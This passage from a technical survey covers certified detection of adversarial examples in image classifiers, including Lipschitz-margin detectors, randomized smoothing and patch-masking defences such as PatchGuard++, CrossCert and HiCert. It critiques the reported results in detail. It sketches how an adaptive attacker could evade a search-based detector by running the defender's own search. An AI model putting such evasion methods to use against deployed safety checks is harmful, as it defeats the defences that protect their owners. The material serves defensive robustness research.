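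The guarantee would matter only for a system that accepts pixel values with more decimal places, such as one where the attacker can feed numbers straight into the model. Even there, the budgets are far smaller than those in common use. Gowal and colleagues certified MNIST classifiers at 0.1 and 0.3, which are at least 33 times 0.003. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 is more than ten times 0.003 and more than 300 times 0.0001.

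The small values of ε used in training make strict's aim look more attainable than it is. When ε is tiny, the widened range is almost the same as the natural one, so training can run smoothly. But the closer the two ranges are, the less room there is for a threshold between clean and altered inputs.

All the CIFAR-10 attacks in the table used changes larger than either training value. The 96.4% for FGSM at 0.02 is therefore a test result, and no proof guarantees it. The 10.9% for BIM at 0.01 doesn't contradict a guarantee at 0.003, because such a guarantee wouldn't have covered those images.

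### How later researchers read the guarantee

*Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* claims that CTT guarantees detection, but Zhang and colleagues credit it only with guaranteeing no false alarms. Their reading is more defensible, because an upper bound over the natural range proves that inputs in that range stay below the threshold.

Even so, crossing a valid threshold proves only that an input lies outside the assumed range, and a smudged lens can push a non-adversarial input outside that range. The detector that Zhang and colleagues tested does not meet the guarantee anyway, since it flagged between 1.1% and 6.4% of clean images in their own comparison.

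## Certified detection from margins and Lipschitz constants

A detector with a no-miss guarantee needs to flag only the altered inputs that change the model's answer, unlike the strict version of the Certifiable Taboo Trap. Such an input has crossed a boundary between two classes, and an attacker who can make only small changes can't push it far past that boundary. Zhang and colleagues use this to build detectors that reject an input when the model's margin on it is too small.

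### Margin, Lipschitz constant and certified radius

The margin q(x) is the chosen class's lead over the runner-up, so scores of 3.0, 2.5 and 0.4 give a margin of 0.5.

A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. Multiplying every score by 10 raises a margin of 0.5 to 5 but changes none of the model's answers or adversarial examples. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) add in *Lipschitz Thinking* that an ordinary network can have a much larger margin than a specially constrained one, even though a much smaller change to the input can reduce its margin to zero.

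The defender also needs to know how fast the scores can change. A model f has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

With L = 1, changing an image by an ℓ2 length of 0.5 moves the list of scores by at most 0.5. The gap between two scores changes most when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, 0.5/√2 each, so the gap changes by at most √2 × 0.5 = 0.707. In general, a change δ can alter the gap by at most cL‖δ‖, where c is √2 for the ℓ2 norm and 2 for ℓ∞. The answer therefore stays the same for any change shorter than the certified radius:

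certified radius = q(x) / (cL).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this for the ℓ2 norm in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. A margin of 0.5 with L = 1 gives a radius of 0.354. Multiplying the scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10, so the radius doesn't change. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the radius, so a model that is confidently wrong about a clean image stays wrong throughout it.

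L is hard to find. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives an upper bound, but it is usually very loose. Ten layers that can each double a difference give a bound of 1,024, even if no difference between two images is doubled by all ten. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports a bound of about 12 million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with 16 for a network trained to keep the bound low. With a bound of 12 million, a detector would refuse practically everything. The attention layers in transformers have no finite constant.

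Designers can instead build networks whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by construction, but this restricts what the network can learn and makes large margins harder to reach. However, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such a network to between one and two billion parameters and raised the share of ImageNet images that these networks provably classify correctly by up to eight percentage points at an ℓ2 budget of 1. This approach doesn't help someone who already has an ordinary pretrained model.

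### How large an adversarial example's margin can be

Zhang and colleagues' central result limits the margin of an adversarial example x̂ made from a clean input x:

q(x̂) ≤ cLε − q(x).

Suppose the model labels the clean image "cat" and the altered one "dog". On the clean image, the cat score exceeds the dog score by at least q(x), because q(x) is the difference between the highest score and the second highest. On the altered image, the dog score exceeds the cat score by at least q(x̂). The difference between the two scores therefore changes by at least q(x) + q(x̂), and an alteration of length ε can change it by at most cLε.

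If L = 1, c = √2 and ε = 0.5, then cLε ≈ 0.707. If the clean image has a margin of 0.5, any adversarial version has a margin of at most 0.707 − 0.5 = 0.207. A defender who knew the clean margin could reject every input with a margin of 0.207 or less and still accept the clean image.

But the defender sees only the image that arrives, and the clean margin could be anything from zero upwards. The defender therefore has to allow for an adversarial example with a margin of up to 0.707 and refuse every image with a margin below that, including the clean image with its margin of 0.5.

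### Refusing small margins when L is known

The resulting rule is to refuse z if q(z) < cLε. It has a no-miss guarantee, which also follows directly from the certified radius. If the detector accepts z, every input within ε of z gets the same answer as z. If z came from an attack, the attacker's starting image is one of those inputs, so the attack can't have changed the answer.

Leino and colleagues built this rule into a classifier in 2021. They added an extra output class that the network predicts whenever the margin is too small, and training discourages the network from predicting it on clean images. They also prove that half the threshold gives a weaker guarantee, that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same answer unless the system rejects at least one of them. The proof uses the midpoint argument that Tramèr uses to turn a classifier into a detector.

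In the example, half the threshold is 0.354. The system now accepts the clean image with a margin of 0.5 and still refuses all its adversarial versions, whose margins are at most 0.207. But a clean image that the system refuses, such as one with a margin of 0.1, may have an adversarial version with a margin of 0.607, which the system accepts. Someone whose banned picture would have gone to a human reviewer could therefore alter it slightly and have it approved automatically. Tramèr's robust risk doesn't capture this weakness, because the refused clean image already counts as a failure.

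Zhang and colleagues tested the full threshold on SortNet, a network that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. For comparison, they also refused any input whose certified radius was below ε, both on SortNet and on CRM, a classifier trained to combine large margins with a low Lipschitz constant. All three detectors caught every attack in the test, but they had very different false positive rates on CIFAR-10:

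| ε (ℓ2) | FPR, margin test on SortNet | FPR, certified-radius rule on SortNet | FPR, certified-radius rule on CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22.0% | 25.2% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues state in their discussion that the fully certified detector has an FPR of 35–41% at ε = 0.5, but their results show 58.5%. The lower figures are for the detectors described below, which lack a full guarantee.

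### Why two identical rules give different results

The difference between the two rules on SortNet is puzzling because the rules are equivalent. One refuses an input when q/(cL) < ε, and the other when q < cLε.

They probably use different values of c. SortNet has a proven Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, where c is 2, so its certified radius is q/2 and the rule refuses margins below 2ε. Zhang and colleagues' formula for ℓ2 uses c = √2, which gives a threshold of about 1.41ε. A lower threshold refuses fewer clean images.

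But a constant of 1 in ℓ∞ doesn't imply a constant of 1 in ℓ2. Consider a model that takes a single number x and gives two classes the scores x and −x. Neither score changes faster than x, so the ℓ∞ constant is 1. The model assigns the clean input −0.01 to the second class. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move it to 0.49, where the first class leads by 0.98. A threshold of √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.707 misses this attack, while a threshold of 2 × 0.5 = 1 catches it.

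SortNet's ℓ∞ proof therefore supports a threshold of 2ε against ℓ2 attacks, since no single pixel can change by more than the ℓ2 length of the whole change. Justifying 1.41ε would require a separate proof that SortNet's ℓ2 constant is 1. Without that proof, the 100% TPR at the lower threshold is only a test result, and the guarantee may not hold at the threshold that gives the lower FPR.

The choice of c doesn't seem to explain the whole gap either, so the two tests probably differ in some other way. At ε = 0.3, the certified-radius rule refuses inputs with margins below 0.6 and has an FPR of 59%. The margin test would have the same threshold at ε = 0.42, where its FPR should be about 48%, judging by the values on either side.

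### Two detectors for pretrained models

For an ordinary pretrained classifier, Zhang and colleagues replace the unknown L with an estimate, L′, made separately for each input. Their simpler detector, D_Adv, works like this:

1. Record the model's answer on the input z and its margin q(z).
2. Attack z with ten steps of BIM, staying within ε of it, and stop if the answer changes. Call the result z′. Let q(z′) be the original class's lead at z′, which is negative if another class has overtaken it.
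3. Estimate L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (c · max(‖z − z′‖, ε)).
4. Refuse z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ cL′ε.

The rule has the form of the central bound, with z′ standing in for the missing clean image. Substituting the estimate into it gives something much simpler. The search never goes further than ε from z, so the maximum in step 3 is always ε, and cL′ε is just q(z) − q(z′). The rule becomes

q(z) + q(z′) ≤ q(z) − q(z′), which means q(z′) ≤ 0.

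The Lipschitz constant cancels out, so D_Adv refuses an input exactly when the defender's own attack changes the answer or produces a tie. Suppose an input has a margin of 3. If the attack reduces the original class's lead to −2, the rule compares 3 − 2 = 1 with 3 + 2 = 5 and refuses. If the attack only reduces the lead to 1, the rule compares 3 + 1 = 4 with 3 − 1 = 2 and accepts.

D_Adv therefore closely resembles A²D, but it checks whether the answer changes within a fixed distance instead of counting the steps until it does.

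The second detector, D_lc, also looks in the opposite direction. It climbs from z towards higher margins for ten steps and calls the end point z̃ the "local centroid". An adversarial example sits near a boundary, so it should have further to climb than a clean image does. D_lc estimates L′ from z̃ and z′, and refuses z if

‖z̃ − z‖ ≥ (q(z̃) + q(z′)) / (cL′) − ε.

Suppose ε is 0.5, the centroid has a margin of 2.0 and is 1.0 away from z, and z′ is 0.5 away from z in the opposite direction, so the centroid and z′ are 1.5 apart. If q(z′) is −0.2, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 1.8/2.2 − 0.5 = 0.73. This is less than the distance of 1.0 from z to the centroid, so D_lc refuses. If q(z′) is 0.2, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 2.2/1.8 − 0.5 = 1.33, which is more than 1.0, so D_lc accepts.

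The two directions are rarely exact opposites, though. If the centroid and z′ are only 1.2 apart, the right-hand side in the second case falls to 0.97, and D_lc refuses even though the search never changed the answer. By the triangle inequality, it also refuses whenever the search changes the answer. So, given the same z′, D_lc refuses everything that D_Adv refuses, and sometimes more.

### What the defender's search decides

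If an attacker changes a clean image by at most ε, the clean image lies within ε of the adversarial one. A perfect search within that distance would therefore always find an input that gets a different answer from the model, so D_Adv would never miss an attack, and we would not need to know L. With a ten-step search, D_Adv misses an attack whenever the search finds no such input.

The false positive rate (FPR) also depends on the search. D_Adv rejects a clean image whenever ten steps of BIM can change the classifier's answer, so its FPR is the success rate of the defender's attack on clean images. If the pretrained classifier is easy to attack, the FPR will be high however well the detector works.

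To guarantee no misses, the detector has to refuse an input only when a *clean* image with a different answer is nearby, and clean photographs of different things are usually far apart. But the search can't determine whether the input it finds across the boundary is a real photograph or a slightly altered version of the starting image. D_Adv refuses in both cases, and most of its false alarms on clean images probably come from altered versions.

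On SortNet, where both kinds of test are possible, D_Adv's search changed the answer on 35.3% of clean images at ε = 0.5, and the margin test with L = 1 refused 58.5%. Most of the difference comes from images for which the bound couldn't rule out an attack but the search didn't find one. D_Adv missed up to 1% of attacks on SortNet, while D_lc missed none, with a false positive rate of 40.7%.

### Results on pretrained classifiers

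Zhang and colleagues tested the detectors on VGG16, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The attacks were BIM, by an attacker unaware of the detector, with budgets measured in ℓ2:

| Classifier | ε | TPR, D_Adv | FPR, D_Adv | TPR, D_lc | FPR, D_lc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.5% | 100% | 29.9% |
| VGG16 | 0.5 | 100% | 92.7% | 100% | 93.6% |
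| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 9.0% | 99.7% | 9.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 34.4% | 99.3% | 32.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 99.8% | 54.8% | 99.8% | 53.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 97.4% | 2.8% | 100% | 3.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.5 | 97.0% | 14.0% | 99.0% | 15.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.0 | 98.0% | 25.0% | 99.3% | 26.6% |

On VGG16, both detectors detected every attack, but at ε = 0.5 they also rejected more than 90% of clean images. At that budget, BIM fooled the undefended classifier on 79% of images and a stronger attack fooled it on 98.5%, so the substitution should give a false positive rate (FPR) between those two figures. D_lc's slightly lower FPR on ResNet-50 at the larger budgets can't come from the same searches that D_Adv used, and presumably reflects differences between runs.

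The budgets are small. An ℓ2 length of 0.1 is enough to change about 650 of the 150,528 numbers in a standard 224 × 224 ImageNet input by one 8-bit step each. The perturbation that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon shifted every number by 0.007, which for an image of that size is an ℓ2 length of 2.7, more than the largest budget in the table.

The detectors do worse when the budget is measured in ℓ∞. On VGG16, D_lc caught 99.5% of attacks at 1.5/255 but had a false positive rate of 80%. At 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the false positive rate was 90.5%.

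Speed may also be a problem. Zhang and colleagues say that a self-driving car's vision system has tens of milliseconds to respond. On the graphics processor they used, D_Adv took an average of 190 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph and D_lc took 421.

### Comparisons with A²D, ContraNet and the Taboo Trap

On ViT-B/16, D_lc did better than A²D at the smaller budgets. At ε = 0.3, it caught 99.0% of attacks with an FPR of 8.2%, compared with 90.3% and 11.2% for A²D. At ε = 1.0, D_lc still caught more attacks, 99.3% against 93.1%, but its FPR rose to 26.6%, while A²D's stayed at 11.2%. A²D's FPR doesn't depend on the attacker's budget because its owner sets the threshold on clean images. A fair comparison at the larger budgets would require loosening A²D's threshold until the two FPRs matched.

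Even with its best result on ViT-B/16, an FPR of 3.6%, D_lc would raise about 360 false alarms for every attack it caught if one input in 10,000 were adversarial.

ContraNet compares an image with a version rebuilt from the model's answer. On CIFAR-10, with its false positive rate fixed at 9.0%, it caught between 75% and 88% of attacks. At ε = 0.3, ContraNet caught 75% of attacks, while D_Adv caught 100% but also flagged 75% of clean inputs, a false positive rate at which many services couldn't operate.

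The comparison with the Certifiable Taboo Trap on CIFAR-10 looks favourable at first:

| Attack | ε | D_Adv, TPR / FPR | D_lc, TPR / FPR | CTT strict, TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 89.0% / 1.0% | 100% / 3.0% | 16.6% / 3.0% |
| PGD | 0.02 | 96.0% / 2.5% | 100% / 6.0% | 49.9% / 3.0% |
| FGSM | 0.02 | 95.0% / 2.5% | 100% / 6.0% | 96.5% / 3.0% |
| FGSM | 0.04 | 93.0% / 5.0% | 100% / 13.0% | 93.1% / 3.0% |

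D_lc is clearly better than CTT against PGD, while the results for FGSM are mixed. But the two methods may not have been tested on attacks of the same size. Zhang and colleagues measure ε in ℓ2. Their figures for CTT against FGSM at 0.02 are almost identical to those from its designers' own tests (96.4% with an FPR of 3.0%), where 0.02 was the shift applied to every pixel. On a CIFAR-10 image, that shift has an ℓ2 length of about 1.1. If Zhang and colleagues reused the earlier results, CTT was tested on changes about 55 times as long as those used for D_lc. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, Zhang and colleagues' own detectors refused more than 99% of clean images.

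### Randomized smoothing as a detector

Randomized smoothing can certify a pretrained classifier without knowing its Lipschitz constant. The method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. If the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, the result can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

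σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The share p has to be estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Estimating p also takes a lot of computation. Leino and colleagues needed more than ten hours to certify the CIFAR-10 test images this way, but less than half a second with their own network, whose Lipschitz constant they had calculated in advance.

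Zhang and colleagues used smoothing to build a detector that refuses an image if its certified radius is below ε. They used 512 noisy copies of each image, which took 3.8 seconds per ImageNet photograph. With ResNet-50, this detector caught 34% of attacks at ε = 0.1 with an FPR of 17%, far worse than D_Adv or D_lc. At ε = 0.6 and above, it refused every clean photograph.

That last result comes from the noise level and the number of copies. Even if all 512 copies agree, the sample only shows that p is at least about 0.987, allowing the usual 0.1% chance of error. The largest possible radius is 0.25 × 2.21 = 0.55, so no photograph could pass at ε = 0.6. With the noise halved, the limit is 0.28, so the FPR on CIFAR-10 reaches 100% at ε = 0.3. More noise or more copies would raise the limit.

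The low TPR is also partly due to the way the comparison was set up. The radius applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, but the test counts whether the attack fooled the original classifier. An image can fool the original classifier even when it labels a large majority of the noisy copies correctly. The detector then accepts the image, which counts as a miss, although a system that returned the majority answer would have been correct. These results are therefore fairly weak evidence about smoothing used in the normal way.

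A "conservative" version caught at least 93% of attacks on CIFAR-10 but refused over 93% of clean images. As described, it refuses an input only if the majority disagrees with the original classifier and the radius is below ε. Requiring both conditions can't produce more refusals than requiring only one, yet at ε = 0.05 this version refused 93% of clean images and the plain one refused 46%. The tested version must therefore have used a different rule from the one described.

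### An attacker who knows about the detector

Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that looks for the wrong answer with the largest margin, on the reasoning that their detectors refuse inputs with small ones. It took 100 steps within the budget. On CIFAR-10, both detectors still caught everything. On ImageNet, some attacks got through:

| ε | Attack fools the classifier | TPR, D_Adv | TPR, D_lc | Fools the classifier and D_Adv | Fools the classifier and D_lc |
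|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1% | 87.4% | 99.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 33.6% | 91.6% | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 46.6% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 1.0 | 70.3% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

These are good results compared with most detectors, many of which caught nothing once the attacker knew about them. But the attack doesn't directly target the detector's test. D_Adv accepts an image if ten steps of BIM fail to change the model's answer, so a direct attack would look for an image from which those steps fail. The attacker could run the defender's search inside the attack and maximise q(z′), the lead that remains afterwards. This may work because the detector relies on a gradient search, and many broken defences have shown that such searches often get stuck.

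Zhang and colleagues write that an adaptive attacker can't bypass the certificate by switching methods. This is true of the margin test when L is a valid bound, but not of D_Adv or D_lc on a pretrained model, because these detectors miss an attack if their search is misled. The defender could use more steps and several random starts to make misses rarer, but the search would take longer and the defender would refuse more clean images.

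### What "cert%" counts

Zhang and colleagues report a third figure for each detector, called cert%. It is the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector refuses and for which the estimate L′ was high enough to satisfy a formal condition. For D_Adv, L′ must be at least

L* = (q(x̂) + q(x)) / (c ‖x̂ − x‖),

the smallest constant for which the central bound holds for this clean image and its adversarial version.

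Suppose the clean image had a margin of 4, the adversarial one has a margin of 3, and the attacker used the whole budget of 0.5. Then L* is 7/0.707 = 9.9. If the defender's search ends with q(z′) = −2, L′ is 5/0.707 = 7.1. D_Adv refuses the image, but the image doesn't count towards cert% because L′ is below L*. If the search reaches −5, L′ is 11.3 and the image counts. When an attack uses its whole budget, the image counts if the search pushes the attacker's class behind by at least the clean image's margin.

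Checking the condition requires the clean image x. Researchers have it because they made the attack, but it isn't available in deployment, so there is no way to tell there whether a particular alarm is certified. The certificate adds little even in an experiment, because anyone who has checked the condition has already run the detector on that image and seen it refuse.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, D_Adv's cert% was 76% against BIM and 9% against the adaptive attack, although D_Adv caught every image in both cases. A guarantee that held for all attacks wouldn't vary with the attack. Cert% measures how far the defender's search got on one set of attacks, and like a TPR, it could be lower on another set.

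Tsuzuku and colleagues had already pointed out in 2018 that an approximate Lipschitz constant can't certify anything. An estimate from one pair of inputs shows only that the scores change at least that fast somewhere, but a guarantee requires an upper limit on how fast they can change anywhere.

Zhang and colleagues can raise cert% by making several estimates and keeping the largest. For D_Adv on ImageNet at ε = 0.1, this raised cert% from 20% to 87% and the FPR by one percentage point, but detection took more than twice as long. The largest value is still an estimate, so the owner has no more of a guarantee about the next attack than before.

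### Fewer false alarms through adversarial training

If the FPR is the share of clean images that the defender can attack successfully, making the classifier more robust should reduce it. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by retraining VGG16 on images attacked with PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5:

| ε | FPR, D_Adv, ordinary training | FPR, D_Adv, adversarial training | FPR, D_lc, ordinary training | FPR, D_lc, adversarial training |
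|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.3% | 4.0% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 7.0% | 29.9% | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 74.8% | 18.0% | 75.8% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 29.8% | 93.6% | 32.2% |

D_lc still caught at least 99% of PGD attacks. D_Adv caught between 92% and 98%, with the lowest rate at the smallest budget. Training on images with added Gaussian noise helped less, and at ε = 0.5 the FPR was still 44% for D_Adv and 52% for D_lc.

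This is a large improvement, but retraining gives up the detectors' main advantage, which is that they work with a model the owner can't change. An owner who can retrain could instead use a robust classifier alone. At the same ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best CIFAR-10 classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 87% of images correctly under attack without refusing any, while D_lc with the retrained VGG16 refuses 32% of clean images.

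## Certified detection by masking images and erasing prompt text

Guarantees based on margins cover small changes spread over the whole input. Someone who sticks a printed square on a road sign changes only one small part of the picture, but can change it as much as they like. Turning a 32 × 32 patch of a colour photograph from black to white is a change of length 55 in ℓ2, while the largest budget in Zhang and colleagues' tests was 1.

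If an attack is confined to one part of the input, a defender can remove it without knowing where it is. The defender removes each possible part in turn and tests what is left, so one of the tested versions is free of the attack, whatever the attacker put there. Researchers have built certified detectors on this idea for images, by covering part of the picture, and for prompts to language models, by erasing some of the text.

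### Why agreement among masked copies is a proof

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that simple attacks broke most existing defences against patches when the attacker knew how the defence worked. They then developed the first certified defence against patches, using interval bound propagation. Masking has since given much better results.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, describe a certified patch detector as three functions:

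- The classifier f gives every image a label.
- The warning function w decides whether to refuse an image. It runs on every image that arrives.
- The certification function v reports whether w is certain to flag every patched version of a clean image that f misclassifies. It needs the image's true label, so the owner runs it on a test set before deployment.

The model's owner decides on the largest patch to defend against, then chooses a set of masks such that at least one completely covers the patch anywhere in the image. In the simplest version, the warning function w flags an image if any masked copy gets a different label from the whole image. The verification function v certifies a clean image if every masked copy gets the true label.

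Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image x with true label y, and the classifier gives the patched image x′ a different label. One of the masks covers the patch. Since x and x′ differ only under that mask, their masked copies are identical, and the classifier labels both y because x is certified. The unmasked x′ gets a different label, so w flags it.

The number of masks determines the amount of computation. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch can start at any of 193 positions along each side, so masks no larger than the patch would require 193 × 193 = 37,249 copies. A 64-pixel mask covers any 32-pixel patch that starts 0 to 32 pixels in from the mask's edge, a range of 33 positions. The owner can move the mask 33 pixels at a time, starting it at 0, 33, 66, 99 and 132, and then at 160 to reach the far edge. These six positions along each side give 36 masks.

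Zhou and colleagues used 36 masks, constructed as in *PatchCleanser* (2021). Checking an image took 155 milliseconds, compared with 4 for the classifier alone. Using four much larger masks reduced this to 20 milliseconds but raised false alarms by about five percentage points.

The simple rule also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the true label. If two images differ only within a patch and the detector accepts both, the model gives them the same label. This is because each accepted image has the same label as all its masked copies, and hiding the patch turns both images into the same copy. If the detector refuses a clean image, the guarantee doesn't cover patched versions of that image. The weaker guarantee that Leino and colleagues obtained from half the margin threshold has the same limit.

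### Minority Reports and PatchGuard++

The first masking detector, from *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020), used many more masks. It moved a 7 × 7 grey square over a 28 × 28 MNIST digit one pixel at a time, which gave a 22 × 22 grid of predictions. Wherever an attacker puts a 5 × 5 patch, nine neighbouring positions of the grey square cover it completely. The predictions at those nine positions are the "minority report", which the attacker can't influence.

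The detector checks every 3 × 3 block of the grid. In the basic version, a block votes for a class if all nine predictions agree on it, and otherwise abstains. The full version drops the lowest of the nine confidence scores for a class, averages the rest and compares the average with a threshold. If the blocks vote for more than one class, the detector raises an alarm.

To certify an image, McCoyd and colleagues require every block to vote for the true class. If even one block abstains, the image is not certified, because the attacker could put the patch where that block's masks cover it and perhaps control all the other votes.

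The classifier must also work on images that are partly masked. McCoyd and colleagues trained theirs on masked images, which hardly changed its accuracy on whole ones. Without this training, the defence was extremely ineffective.

Minority Reports runs the classifier hundreds of times even for a tiny image. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, reduced the cost by masking the network's internal features instead of its pixels. Their network computes each feature from a 33 × 33 region of the image, so a patch can affect only the features whose regions overlap it. If the patch is p pixels wide, each region r pixels wide and neighbouring regions s pixels apart, a mask that covers

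⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features on each side is large enough. For a 32-pixel patch and regions spaced 8 pixels apart, that is 8 × 8 features. The network computes the features once, and only the last, cheap step has to run again for each mask.

PatchGuard++ ignores masked predictions whose confidence is below a threshold τ. It raises an alarm only if a confident masked prediction disagrees with the prediction for the whole image, and certifies an image only if every masked prediction is correct and confident. Lowering τ therefore increases the number of certified images and the number of false alarms.

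In the results for both methods, an image counts as correct only if the detector accepts it and gives it the right label. Each cell gives the share of clean images that are correct, followed by the share that are certified:

| Method | Dataset | Patch, share of image | Fewest false alarms | Most images certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Reports | MNIST | 3.2% | 99.4% / 64.2% | 95.1% / 94.9% |
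| Minority Reports | FashionMNIST | 3.2% | 93.9% / 42.0% | 85.4% / 84.3% |
| Minority Reports | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 92.4% / 43.8% | 78.8% / 77.6% |
| PatchGuard++ | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 84.8% / 68.9% | 78.0% / 76.3% |
| PatchGuard++ | ImageNette | 2% | 96.9% / 87.7% | 95.3% / 92.9% |
| PatchGuard++ | ImageNet | 2% | 62.9% / 28.0% | 60.9% / 39.0% |

ImageNette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Minority Reports' classifier was right on 92.5% of whole images, so certifying 77.6% of them meant refusing roughly 14% that it would have classified correctly. That is a lot of correct answers to lose, but Chiang and colleagues' interval-bound defence was right on only 47.8% of clean images and certified 30.3%.

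PatchGuard++ did about as well as Minority Reports on CIFAR-10 with a hundredth of the computation. Its weakness on ImageNet comes largely from its network, which can only combine evidence from small regions and is therefore less accurate even on unaltered images. Later methods, such as PatchCensor and ViP, used vision transformers, which remain accurate when part of the picture is missing. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that, against a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchCensor certified 66.2% of ImageNet images and ViP certified 74.0%.

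### CrossCert and alarms that an attacker can trigger

If a patch changes the label of even one masked copy, the detector refuses the image, whether or not the classifier's answer changes. *PatchCleanser* points out that an attacker can force Minority Reports to always abstain. That may be all an attacker needs to stop a self-driving car or send every passport photograph to a human officer.

CrossCert gives some images a stronger certificate, called "unwavering", which guarantees that every patched version of the image gets the right label and raises no alarm. To do this, CrossCert runs two defences that try to recover the right label, and raises an alarm if their answers differ.

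The first is a slightly modified PatchCleanser, which labels masked copies of the image. If the labels differ, it adds a second mask to each copy and looks for a copy whose label stays the same wherever the second mask goes. The second mask should make no difference when the first already hides the patch. PatchCleanser certifies a clean image if every pair of masks leaves the label unchanged. CrossCert also raises an alarm if PatchCleanser finds no copy with a stable label and falls back on a majority vote.

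The second defence classifies many small pieces of the image and takes the majority label. If a patch can touch at most Δ pieces, it can switch at most Δ votes from the leading label to a rival. This shrinks the lead by at most 2Δ, so a lead of more than 2Δ is safe. For example, if all five pieces vote for "panda" and a patch can touch two of them, the worst possible result is three votes to two, and "panda" still wins.

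If both defences are certified for the same label, no patch can make them disagree, so the image receives the unwavering certificate. If only one is certified, an attacker may fool the other, but the two answers will then differ and CrossCert will raise an alarm. The full method also certifies an image for detection if no patch position lets an attacker make both defences output the same wrong label.

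| Dataset | Patch, share of image | Right label on clean images | Certified detection | Unwavering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 81.7% | 67.8% | 44.7% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 81.8% | 63.2% | 39.5% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 81.6% | 59.5% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.4% | 92.8% | 84.0% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.4% | 92.5% | 73.2% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.7% | 91.6% | 67.7% |

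With a 2% patch on ImageNet, CrossCert certified detection for about 11 percentage points fewer images than ViP did. But for about 40% of images, an attacker can't trigger an alarm. An owner whose fallback is expensive might well prefer CrossCert, although running two defences makes it much slower.

These tests also show how much the option to refuse helps against patches, a case that Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover. PatchCleanser alone, which always has to give the right label, was certified on 57.8% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image. PatchCensor, which may refuse and uses the same kind of transformer, was certified on 66.2%.

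### Certifying images whose masked copies disagree

Methods that require every masked copy to have the true label all fail on the same images. For example, 34 of the 36 masked copies of a "50 km/h" sign might get the right label, while the other two, whose masks hide part of the "50", are labelled "100 km/h". An attacker who puts the patch under one of those two masks may be able to make the model label the unmasked image and all the other copies "100 km/h" too. The labels then all agree, so the detector doesn't flag the image.

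In December 2025, the CrossCert group presented HiCert, which uses the classifier's confidence on the masked copies it mislabels. HiCert certifies a clean image if every mislabelled copy has a confidence below a threshold τ. It flags an incoming image if any masked copy gets a different label from the whole image or has a confidence below τ.

The proof again uses the masked copy that hides the patch. This copy is the same before and after the attack. If the classifier gives it the true label, that label disagrees with the attacker's wrong label, and HiCert raises an alarm. If the classifier gives it a wrong label, the confidence is below τ, and the attacker can't increase it because the patch is hidden. HiCert then flags the image for low confidence, even if all the labels agree. In the road-sign example, if the classifier was only 60% confident about the two "100" copies and τ is 0.8, the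 attack no longer works.

On ImageNet, with a 32-pixel patch and a classifier that is right on 82.5% of clean images, HiCert certified almost every image that the classifier got right. Zhou and colleagues compared it with the simple agreement rule and with PatchGuard++'s confidence rule, all using the same network and masks:

| Rule | Certified and correctly classified | Also accepted when clean | False alarms on correctly classified images |
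|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0.7% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 61.4% | 5.6% |
| Simple agreement | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% |

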